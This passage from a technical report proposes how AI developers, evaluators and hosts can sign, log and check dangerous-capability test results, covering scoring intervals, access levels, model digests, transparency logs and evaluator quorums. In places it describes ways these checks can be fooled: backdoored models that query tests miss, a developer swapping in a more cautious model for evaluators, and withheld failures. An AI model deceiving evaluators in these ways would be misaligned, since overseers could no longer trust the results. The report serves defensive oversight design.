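The number of attempts affects the score. If M had a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it would have a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. An attacker can try again, so counting any success is the right choice here, but H could not compare the score with one based on a single attempt. The interval comes from the 120 tasks, not the 1,200 attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

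The conclusion has to specify how A applied the threshold. If M had completed 6 tasks, its score would have been 5%, half the threshold, but M would still have failed because the interval would have reached 10.6%. H published the rule before the test, so A could not choose the more convenient reading afterwards.

The version of the test can also change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about virology laboratory work. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first result could reasonably have concluded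 that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

A gives both the testing dates and the signing date because H counts its 90 days from the last day of testing. If H counted from the signing date, an evaluator could make an old test look recent by signing the result late.

The entry on the developer's rights is necessary because terms vary even within one company. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish about tests they ran before a model's release, but not about independent tests of the released model. A should record both what rights D had and how D used them, because twenty redactions in the results section would be a reason for concern, but two about filter settings would not.

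### How much access the evaluator had

A low score is weaker evidence of safety if the evaluator had few ways to look for a problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing an evaluator's access to a model.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
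|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning traces, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, hazardous topics in the training data, assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens | Adds run-time settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
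| AL3 | Adds the model's internal activity and full access to its filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

These levels describe what the evaluator received, whereas the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* concern confidence in the finished audit.

Under the paper's scheme, a developer can offer different levels for different kinds of access, so a single label can mislead. Suppose D gives A everything that AL1 lists for the model, and 20 business days, but refuses to disclose which hazardous topics D included in the training data. If A wrote "AL1", it would overstate its access. A should give separate levels for the model, information and time, and mark the information as below AL1.

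The access H should require depends on the claim. A's claim is about what a user can get out of M with the safeguards on. Such a user can only send queries, so AL1 is a reasonable match. AL1 would not be enough for a claim that M has no hidden harmful behaviour. Charnock and colleagues point out that queries can't cover the enormous range of possible inputs, and that query-based tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

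Evaluators often have far less time than the paper recommends. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest arrangement lasted over five weeks, but it didn't name the evaluators, so outsiders can't easily confirm this.

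### What can stay confidential

A can sign a complete record without publishing all of it. A puts digests of the task set, the transcripts and the full report in the statement and keeps the files private. In a dispute, A shows a file to a reader whom both sides accept. The reader computes the file's digest and checks it against the one in the statement to confirm that A has not changed the file since signing.

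It is sensible to keep parts of a cyber test secret. Published tasks could help attackers, and a developer could train its next model on them, which would spoil the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method, but withhold hazardous data and details of how they got past safeguards.

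A digest is a good way to hide the contents of a long file, but not a short or predictable value. Suppose A replaces the fee for a job, a whole number of dollars up to a million, with its digest. Anyone with a laptop can compute the digest of every possible fee within seconds and see which one matches. A can prevent this by appending a long random number to the fee before computing the digest. A can later disclose both the fee and the random number to whoever is entitled to see them.

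H can't apply a rule to a value it can't read, so the score, threshold, conclusion, dates, access, limitations and conflicts have to be in plain text. The system prompt can be included as only a digest, because H has a copy of the prompt from D and can check that it matches the digest.

A digest also doesn't show whether the hidden file is any good. A second evaluator could read A's tasks and sign a short statement that they are a fair test of the skill they target. Reed and colleagues apply a similar rule when they grade developers' reports. If a report omits a detail and cites security, they still count the detail as reported when a third party has attested to it.

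### Tying the result to the right model

With open weights, anyone can compute M's digest. A downloads the files, runs its tests on them and records their digest, and H can repeat the calculation on its own copy. But a matching digest doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in service. Hosts often quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. They may do this as the model loads, which leaves the files and their digest unchanged. *Best Practice*, guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It names quantisation, faulty software and badly configured prompt templates among the causes of poor service. A should record who ran the model and with what settings, and H should use the same settings.

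Closed weights are a harder problem. D tells A the digest of M, and A copies it into the statement. H computes the digest of the files it received from D. If the two match, H knows that it has the files whose digest D gave A, but it doesn't know that those files produced the answers A scored. D could have connected A's interface to a more cautious model, by mistake or on purpose, and every signature would still be valid and the digests would still match. A's entry therefore includes the words "as supplied by D".

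Even an honest developer can give evaluators a version other than the final one, as Anthropic did when it gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which Anthropic compared with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final version. That was a sensible way to relate the findings to the final version, but the evidence about that version came from Anthropic. To make this clear, the evaluator could sign the result on the snapshot and the developer could sign the comparison. The comparison should not satisfy a gate that requires independent evidence about the final version.

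Longer tests can make the mismatch worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's version is no longer close enough to the released one. A could deal with this by testing a snapshot thoroughly and then repeating a smaller set of tasks on the final version.

A change to the safeguards can matter as much as a change to the model. In A's second run, with the safeguards off, M completed 42 of the 120 tasks, or 35%. Both runs used the same weights, so they have the same model digest. If D loosens its filters after the test, the rate could rise from about 3% towards 35% without changing the digest. H has to be especially careful because hosts may run their own filters. It can rely on A's result only if it uses the safeguards that A tested. Otherwise, it has to pay for a new test with its own safeguards.

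Later training changes the digest completely, whether it corrects a minor fault or teaches M a new skill. H can tell from the mismatch that A's result doesn't cover the new version, but not how much M's behaviour has changed. H should ask for a new test, which may be short if D explains what it changed and A finds the explanation credible.

H and A can choose among several ways to link a result to a version.

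| Method | What H learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Version name in D's interface | Which version D claims A tested | D can reuse the name for another model |
| Digest supplied by D | Which files D claims A tested | A cannot check the claim |
| D's signed statement that these files answered A's requests | The same, with lasting proof that D made the claim | D may be mistaken or dishonest |
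| Comparison of answers from the tested and released versions | Whether behaviour has changed a lot | Small or rare changes go unnoticed |
| Digest computed by A on D's machines | Which files were on the machine A inspected | Another machine may have answered |
| Open weights that A runs itself | Which files A tested | H may run them differently |

Hardware attestation, the subject of a later section, could replace D's word with a measurement by the processor.

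For a closed model, H should at least require D's signed statement. It takes D almost no effort to produce and would be awkward evidence against D if it turned out to be false. It is also useful for A to compare answers from the test version and the released version. Suppose A sends 500 harmful requests to the test version, which refuses 90% of them, and then sends the same requests to the released version. Chance alone would rarely move the refusal rate by more than about four percentage points, so a fall to 80% shows that something has changed, while a fall to 88% may be due to chance. The international network notes that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, so A can't expect the answers to match word for word.

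### Published reporting standards

A could draw its list of fields from existing publications. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, and a report earns one point, half a point or none for each item on its checklist. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends reporting six kinds of information about the circumstances of an evaluation. The international network's guidance covers what outside evaluators should record when they run automated tests.

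| A's field | Closest published recommendation |
|---|---|
| Model version | STREAM asks for the exact version; the network adds who served it |
| Safeguards | STREAM and the network ask which were active |
| Test suite and version | The network recommends numbered versions and the identifier of the exact test code |
| Attempts and uncertainty | STREAM and the network ask for both |
| Threshold | STREAM asks which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability |
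| Access | *Audit Cards* covers access, time, computing power and funding |
| Expiry | *Audit Cards* asks when the evaluation becomes obsolete |
| Conflicts | *Audit Cards* covers the evaluator's integrity |

These documents also suggest improvements to A's statement. STREAM asks for a sample question and answer, and A could include one harmless task without spoiling the rest. It also asks for any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and serious mistakes. A should therefore state that it kept the 120 tasks out of its preparations.

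A can't claim full compliance with either STREAM or the network's guidance, because neither covers a test like this one. The current version of STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, and the network leaves out attacks on safeguards and refers evaluators elsewhere for more detail on AI agents. The advice on keeping records is just as useful for A's test, so A should list which recommendations it followed. Neither STREAM's checklist nor the network's guidance includes a digest of the model, so A has to add one to let software match the result to the right files.

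### What published evaluations leave out

Published evaluations rarely contain all this information. Reed and colleagues compared three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed at the time, with STREAM. Two of them graded most of the tests independently, and all three settled disagreements. Even on their best-documented tests, OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have used it as a guide.

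*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found more serious gaps in about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model and test measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt or the temperature. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

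The survey also found little independent checking, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but readers can't tell when the settings are unpublished.

These figures give only a rough idea of the quality of outside safety tests. The survey covers all kinds of benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, and its software collects information automatically, so it may miss settings that an organisation published elsewhere. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, but that figure depends on how much they chose to look for. A missing detail doesn't mean that the evaluator did poor work. As the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*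 explains, a blank means only that nobody reported the information. The effect on a gate is much the same, though, because H can't approve M on the basis of a setting it doesn't know. H's software should reject any statement with a required field missing, and A should write "none" or "not disclosed by D" where it has nothing else to enter.

### Hugging Face's verification token

Hugging Face already runs a simple version of this. In February 2026 it launched Community Evals, which collects benchmark scores from model pages into public rankings, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Each score is stored in a short text file alongside the model. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires the file to state the benchmark, task and score. The benchmark's version, the date, the source, notes and a verification token are optional.

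The token is meant as cryptographic proof that someone can audit the evaluation. A score with a valid token gets the "verified" badge, which is for tests run on Hugging Face's own computing service. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes a field that software can read to check whether a result "has been independently verified", so a buyer could write a program that ignores every score without the badge. The word "independently" overstates this, because the badge depends on where the test ran, not on who ran it. A developer could apparently earn it by testing its own model on Hugging Face's service.

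The scheme shows that a large site can attach a checkable token to a test result and let other people's software act on it. But the file has no dedicated field for the model's digest, the margin of error, a threshold, the evaluator's access or its conflicts of interest. Hugging Face still labels the feature a work in progress. A's test, which uses a closed network and safeguards that can be switched on and off, would also be much harder to run on a shared service than a fixed list of questions.

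Hugging Face also lets interested parties remove results from view. Anyone can propose a score for any model, but if there is a dispute, the model's author can close the proposal, which removes the score from the model's page. A benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from its ranking, which also hides the model's scores on that benchmark from the public on the model's page. These powers help them deal with false or mistaken scores, but a developer could also use them to remove an accurate score it dislikes. A buyer who looks only at the model's page would not know the score had existed. An evaluator that signs its own results can send an unfavourable one straight to the gate operator, even if the developer dislikes it.

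## Recording keys and results in a public log

If an evaluator finds a problem in model M but has promised the developer not to send the signed result to host H, H may never learn that the result exists. Chueayen points out that the signer chooses the date in a signed record, so a valid signature shows that evaluator A wrote "7 May" but doesn't prove that A signed on that day. If somebody steals B's key, B can't see what the thief signs with it.

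A public log is an append-only list of signed statements, or their digests, that outsiders can copy and check. When A submits a result, the log operator appends it and returns a receipt, which is evidence that the result existed by the time it was logged. B can watch the log for results that carry B's signature but that B never signed. If the operator later changes or removes an entry, anyone who kept an earlier record of the log can detect the change.

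A public log can hold false results because the operator checks the signature but not the finding. The IETF standard for such logs states that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. If A discovers a mistake, it can't delete the entry, so it logs a correction that refers to the same subject.

### A tree of four results

Most public logs use a structure called a Merkle tree to combine the digests of all their entries into a single digest. They typically calculate digests with SHA-256, which is too laborious to do by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers instead. It combines two digests by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the products, and keeping the last two digits.

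| Entry | Result on model M | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, cyber | 12 |
| 2 | B, biology | 47 |
| 3 | C, cyber | 85 |
| 4 | C, biology | 31 |

The operator combines the digests in pairs:

1. Entries 1 and 2 give 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so their combined digest is 65.
2. Entries 3 and 4 give 3 × 85 + 7 × 31 = 472, so theirs is 72.
3. Those two give 3 × 65 + 7 × 72 = 699, so the digest of the whole tree is 99.

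This last number is the root. The operator signs it together with the number of entries, and the signed summary is called a checkpoint.

Suppose H wants to confirm that C's cyber result is in the log. H computes the result's digest, 85, and the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of two numbers, 31 and 65. H combines 85 with 31 to get 72, then 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the root. H doesn't need to see the other three results. If someone had altered C's result so that its digest became 86, H would have got 75 and then 20, and rejected the result. The toy method is easy to cheat because many different entries lead to 99, a weakness that SHA-256 doesn't have.

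An inclusion proof grows by only one digest each time the log doubles. The IETF's sample proof, for a log of 8 entries, contains 3 digests. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries contains 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the log grows to eight entries and the four new ones combine to 40. The new root is 77, because 3 × 99 + 7 × 40 = 577. H, which kept the old root of 99, asks the operator for the 40, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the new checkpoint. If the operator had changed an old entry, the left half would no longer be 99 and H's result would not match the checkpoint. Some other log sizes need a few more digests.

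The June 2026 standard *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a common format for both proofs. The software that checks them can still have flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22703* describes one in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, that let an attacker attach an unrelated log entry. Sigstore has fixed it, but H should confirm that its own software checks that the entry matches the result.

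### Trusted timestamps

If the log operator also supplies the time, a dishonest operator can backdate an entry. A timestamp authority is a separate service that receives a digest, adds the current time and signs both, without seeing the contents. The first version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, returned signed timestamps itself, but the second relies on a separate authority for them (*Rekor v2 GA*, 2025). A later section explains how timestamps also help after a key theft.

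A timestamp sets only the latest date on which A could have written its result. A could have written it in January and had it stamped in May. A can also set an earliest date by including the log's newest root in the statement, since nobody could have known that number before the operator published it. Neither date shows when A ran the tests, so H still has to take A's word for that unless A logged its plan beforehand.

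### Two histories and the witnesses who catch them

Suppose a thief with B's key signs a false pass for M, and the log operator is an accomplice. The operator can create a split view by keeping two trees, one with the false pass to show H and one without it to show B. Every proof passes verification because each tree is valid by itself. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, also describe a rollback, in which the operator presents an old, valid history that lacks the latest entries. They note that detecting either attack normally requires someone other than the operator.

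H and B could catch the operator by comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots, both signed by the operator, prove that it cheated. But H and B may never think to compare, so witnesses do it routinely. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but it takes several to catch a split view.

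Readers must require enough witness signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers accept any two signatures, the operator can show one tree to two witnesses and a different tree to another two. If readers require three, the two groups must share at least one witness, and an honest one would refuse to sign the second tree. Requiring four is safer because the groups then share at least three witnesses, and the operator would have to corrupt them all. But readers then couldn't accept new checkpoints if two witnesses went offline. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes how the Sigsum logging system packages such a rule with the keys of the trusted logs and witnesses, so readers don't have to write their own policies.

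Witness networks are still immature. transparency.dev counts 15 ArmoredWitness devices, purpose-built machines kept by trusted custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the network, so H should be cautious about treating them as 15 independent witnesses. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists one witness for testing and one for staging, and the production version is still under construction.

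Logs can also fail by accident. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired a log after a software bug put incorrect data at two entries in its tree. Requiring receipts from two logs protects against this, but only if the checking software counts the logs correctly. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, one of Sigstore's software libraries used to count entries instead of logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy a rule requiring several.

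### Certificate Transparency, Rekor and SCITT

The largest system of public logs records website certificates. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Google's engineers later designed Certificate Transparency, which lets a site's owner see every logged certificate issued in the site's name. The system is now close to universal. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* reports that Chrome required certificate authorities to start logging every certificate by 15 June 2026.

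Operators are also moving to static logs, a cheaper design that serves the tree as ordinary files. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static ones. In late 2025, DeBlasio (2025) wrote in *Discussion* that Chrome's team was increasingly comfortable with dropping its requirement for one older-style log. Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates, so an evaluator can copy the method but can't submit a safety result.

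Rekor accepts signed results. Its second version became generally available in October 2025, but Sigstore has since decided to keep the first as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, because switching would break some users' software. Users can opt into version 2, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a project that uses it by default. When Sigstore launched version 2, it promised to build in witnesses "soon". Version 2 doesn't store the signed statements themselves, so A would have to keep its result and the inclusion proof together.

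The IETF's June 2026 standard defines SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general design for logs of signed statements. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the companion specification for how software communicates with such a log, was still a draft in May. SCITT requires operators to log their admission rules, so outsiders can check whether an operator wrongly rejected a result. It also requires a different signing format from the one A uses, so A would have to wrap its result in a second envelope.

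Today, an evaluator that wants to log its results should use Rekor, because it is already running and B can monitor the log for misuse of B's key. SCITT is the better basis for a dedicated log of safety tests, because its statements carry a subject identifier. If evaluators use the same identifier for M, readers can collect everything those evaluators have logged about it.

### Logging the commission before the test

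A log of finished results does little to stop people withholding unfavourable ones. The IETF acknowledges that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and advises readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This stops an evaluator from using an unlogged pass but doesn't expose an unlogged failure, because nobody presents one to H. A developer could hire several evaluators and show H only the best results; a later section gives the arithmetic.

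The remedy is to log each commission, meaning any agreement to test a model, paid or not, along with the test plan before the test begins. A missing result then leaves a visible gap. Suppose the log contains these entries about M:

| Date in 2027 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 April | A will test M for cyber risk, result due 14 May |
| 1 April | B will test M for cyber risk, result due 14 May |
| 2 April | C will test M for cyber risk, result due 14 May |
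| 7 May | A reports a pass |
| 12 May | C reports a pass |

The results from A and C satisfy H's rule of two passing results, so without the April entries H would have approved M's cyber tests. On 15 May, H sees that B's result is missing and asks why. B replies that developer D cut off its access after nine days, by which time M had completed 15 of B's tasks. H holds M back until B finishes its test.

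Medical research uses the same remedy. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient. Many registered trials still report late or not at all, so H has to decide in advance what to do when a result is missing. It could refuse the model until the evaluator logs a result or a signed explanation. But an evaluator that went bankrupt could then block a model indefinitely, so a person at H should be able to make an exception and record the reason.

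Two research designs already make a log entry before the action it covers. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the system logs a digest of each application before an AI model scores it. Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, logs any user data before an AI agent may send it outside, and blocks the transfer if it can't make the entry. This added only about 0.5% to the time taken on a benchmark of agent tasks. Evaluators should likewise not start a test until they hold a receipt for the commission.

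### What developers and evaluators would have to accept

A developer would have to sign each commission and let the evaluator log the outcome, even if the test ended early or went badly. Contracts that give the developer a veto over publication, as OpenAI's do for pre-release tests, would need to change. The developer would also have to use one identifier for the model throughout, so it couldn't hide a failure by calling the next snapshot a new model. The evaluator can log the model's exact digest with the result, because the final version may not exist when testing is arranged.

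The evaluator would have to log its plan, including the threshold and the number of attempts, and log any change before it sees the scores. It would also have to meet the deadline or explain the delay. Either party should be able to log a commission without the other. Chueayen notes that finding an omission requires a record that the issuer doesn't produce, and if D omits an entry that B has logged, comparing their records reveals the omission.

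Advance logging can't expose a test that D and an evaluator agree to keep secret. They could run it privately and log a commission only once they knew M would pass. H can make this riskier for D by requiring it to sign a statement that nobody else has tested M for the same risk. A former employee could then show that D had lied by producing an old email about the secret test.

### Keeping dangerous findings out of the log

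The log needs only a digest of the plan and of the full report. As with the confidential fields in A's statement, the evaluator should add a long random number before computing each digest. This is essential for the verdict because it has only two possible values. A would send the report and the random number to H, and perhaps to a government institute, but publish neither.

Developers will also want to hide that a new model exists. The entry could replace M's name with a code that D reveals to H later, but D's name, the evaluator's name and the deadline should stay readable so that H can ask D to account for every entry under D's name. Rivals would learn roughly how much testing D had arranged and when, and the IETF warns that even the order of entries can be revealing. This seems acceptable, since hiding D's name would also let D hide a failure.

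### Who runs the log and who watches it

Neither a developer nor an evaluator should run the log alone, because either might want to hide some results. An evaluators' association could run one log, and a state that already keeps a register of evaluators could run another. Cost should not prevent this. Feisty Duck, a publisher on internet security, puts the running cost of Tuscolo, the first static certificate log, at about $10,000 a year, although staff for a new service would cost far more. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding a transparency log to a small service in under 500 lines of code.

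The operator also needs a plan for closing the log. Valsorda (2026) explains in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that when Tuscolo's operators retired one section, it exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes, so they shared it as a torrent. A million safety results of 10 kilobytes each would take up only about 10 gigabytes, so H could keep a complete copy on a laptop.

Each evaluator should watch the log for entries under its own key. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) argues that regular monitoring reveals a compromised signing identity much sooner than waiting for somebody to notice other traces would. The alert still comes after the forgery, so H could wait two working days before acting on a new result, to give B time to object. Gate operators should watch for overdue results, and journalists could too.

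### When the log is unreachable

H can check a receipt without contacting the log, because the receipt contains the proof and the operator's signature. H needs a connection only to look for missing results and recent corrections. Sigstore's stated availability target for the public Rekor service is 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year.

If the log is down when H is considering a new model, H should wait. If H skipped the check during outages, attackers would have a reason to cause them. But shutting off a model already in service would hurt customers without any new evidence against the model, so H could use its last copy of the log to keep serving the model for up to a week, then have a person decide. An evaluator that can't log a commission should use a second log or start the test a day late.

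## Checking signed results at the gate

Once the evaluators have signed and logged their results on model M, host H has to use them to make a decision. Its software should run the same steps every time, so that nobody skips one because a customer is waiting. The first seven steps apply to each result separately, and the last two to the model as a whole.

### The nine steps

1. Compute the digest of M's files and compare it with the digest in the result.
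2. Verify the signature.
3. Find the signing key on the recognised list.
4. Confirm that H recognised the evaluator for this risk area on the date it signed.
5. Check for revocations, and check the proof that the result is in a public log.
6. Check how old the test is, and compare the tested configuration with the one H will run.
7. Compare the finding with H's threshold.
8. Count the evaluators whose results passed, and apply the quorum.
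9. Record the decision.

| Step | What it stops | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digest | A result for another version of M | The result names a snapshot from March |
| 2. Signature | Changes after signing | Someone turned 14% into 4%, and the signature is invalid |
| 3. Key | An impostor who signs with a new key | The signature is valid, but the key is not on the list |
| 4. Recognition | Work outside the evaluator's field, or after its recognition ended | A signs a biology result |
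| 5. Revocation and log | Stolen keys, withdrawn results and hidden failures | B has reported its key stolen, or the log shows a test with no result |
| 6. Age and configuration | Outdated tests, and tests with other safeguards | The test ended 94 days ago, or the filter's digest differs |
| 7. Threshold | A "pass" by a laxer standard | The evaluator's conclusion is "pass", but the interval reaches 12% |
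| 8. Quorum | Reliance on one mistaken or dishonest evaluator | Two results pass, but B signed both |
| 9. Record | Disputes about what H knew, and quiet changes to the rules | The software can't save the record, so it doesn't release M |

SLSA's *Build*, the verification guide of an open framework for software security, places the signature check before the digest check. Starting with the digest saves a little work because it discards results about other models immediately. Either order is safe as long as the software relies on nothing in the result until it has verified the signature. SLSA also has the verifier check the statement's type. H needs this check because A signs its test plans as well as its results, and software without it could accept a signed plan as a signed pass.

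The dates in step 4 can mislead. If H stops recognising an evaluator on 1 June, the evaluator could sign a result in July but date it 20 May. H can catch this by requiring both the signing date and the date of the log entry to fall within the period of recognition. If recognition simply expires after an evaluator has signed and logged a result, the result can still count until it is too old.

For step 7, H can't use the same percentage threshold for every test, because M might complete 3% of A's tasks but 20% of an easier set. H should agree with each evaluator on the tasks and the threshold before testing starts.

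H can use existing software for some of this work. According to Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations*, the signing tool Cosign can verify a signed statement and check its contents against rules written in CUE or Rego, two languages for this purpose. For step 9, H can use SLSA's ready-made *verification summary* format, which records who made the check and when, the digests of the policy and of the statements considered, and whether the outcome was "PASSED" or "FAILED". If H signs this record, a customer who trusts H can rely on H's check instead of repeating it.

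### Three published designs

Three papers from 2026 propose checks similar to this one, though none of them tested its design on AI safety results.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a gate for models, datasets and software that an organisation wants to bring into its systems. The gate verifies any signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks them. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows signs of an attack, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

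*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) covers single actions by AI agents, such as prescribing a controlled drug. The agent declares its intended action and receives a random identifier. Independent sources, such as a patient records system and a licence register, each sign one fact together with that identifier. A central hub verifies the signatures with keys it already holds, checks that the identifiers match and that nothing is missing or out of date, and applies fixed rules. It refuses by default. The identifier prevents an agent from using one patient's clearance for another. At H's gate, the model's digest links the evidence to the decision in much the same way, and other hosts can reuse the result for the same model.

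*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the design closest to H's quorum. Several evaluators examine the same request by an AI agent to change a cloud system, and each can approve, reject or abstain. The request fails if an evaluator with a veto rejects it or if the number of rejections reaches a limit. Otherwise, it passes if enough evaluators approve and is escalated if they don't. High-risk requests need four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator.

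Only He and Yu report measurements. They put 10,000 synthetic requests through a prototype, which blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. A simpler check of the rules let 336 of those through. In 200 cases, an evaluator produced malformed output, and relying on a single evaluator would have let 61 of them proceed. He and Yu designed both the rules and the unsafe requests, so the perfect score shows that the software enforces its rules but, as they acknowledge, not that the rules are right.

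Most of their evaluators are also small programs that answer in milliseconds, whereas A may spend weeks looking for a dangerous ability that nobody has defined precisely. The test is good evidence that combining several verdicts is quick (58 milliseconds per decision on average), but weak evidence about whether A, B and C would catch a dangerous model.

The other two designs have less evidence behind them. Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype but gives no measurements. Tan and colleagues have only a plan to test their gate on known malicious files and count how many harmless files it wrongly stops.

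Salfeld-Nebgen also points to the time between a check and the action it permits. After H checks a result, the evaluator might withdraw it, or someone at H might load the wrong files. Expiry dates limit this risk, but a safety test takes weeks, so its result can't expire within minutes as a drug clearance might. H should check for revocations again just before M goes live. To catch wrong files, H can also do what Shiina and colleagues' software does and compare the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) with fixed digests before loading the model.

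### When information is missing

H's software rejects any result that lacks a required field, but H still has to decide whether to refuse the model, admit it anyway, or hold it until somebody supplies the missing information. Admitting it would be a mistake, because developers would then have a reason to leave out any setting they knew would count against their model.

Immediate refusal is safe, but it treats a clerical error like a dangerous finding. It suits Salfeld-Nebgen's drug prescriptions because the agent can fetch the missing document and try again. A new safety test may take a month, so H should hold the model, as Tan and colleagues propose, and tell the developer which field is missing and who can supply it. H should also set a deadline, perhaps 14 days, after which it refuses the model. Otherwise, held models would pile up and staff would be tempted to approve them anyway.

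The decision record should distinguish a model that lacks evidence from one that failed a test. SLSA's format has no value for "held", so H would have to add a field.

H also needs a rule for unexpected information in a result. SLSA recommends that software reject any build parameter it doesn't recognise. If A's result lists a tool that H's software doesn't recognise, the software can't determine whether the tool made M more capable during the test or whether H's customers will have it. A person should check both before H accepts the result.

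### How many evaluators to require

Suppose three evaluators each wrongly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three pass it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Exactly two pass it 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time, because any one of the three could be the evaluator that gets it right. A rule that requires at least two passes therefore admits an unsafe model 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a rule that requires all three.

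Now suppose something misleads all three evaluators together 5% of the time, while each still errs 10% of the time overall. In the remaining 95% of cases, each evaluator errs independently about 5.3% of the time, and at least two err about 0.8% of the time. The two-of-three rule then admits an unsafe model about 5% + 0.95 × 0.8% = 5.8% of the time. Requiring all three to approve the model lowers this only to 5.0%.

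Stricter rules also refuse more safe models. The last column assumes that each evaluator wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Passes required | Admits an unsafe model, independent errors | Admits an unsafe model, 5% shared cause | Refuses a safe model, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
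| Two of two | 1.0% | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |

If errors are independent, requiring approval from all three evaluators instead of two makes sense when an unsafe model would do enormous harm. With the shared cause, the stricter rule lowers the rate of unsafe approvals by less than one percentage point, and H would still turn away many more safe models. H's rule is in effect two of three for cyber risk but two of two for biology. Adding a third biology evaluator while still requiring two approvals would greatly reduce how many safe models H refuses, with little loss of safety if shared errors are common.

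### Where shared errors come from

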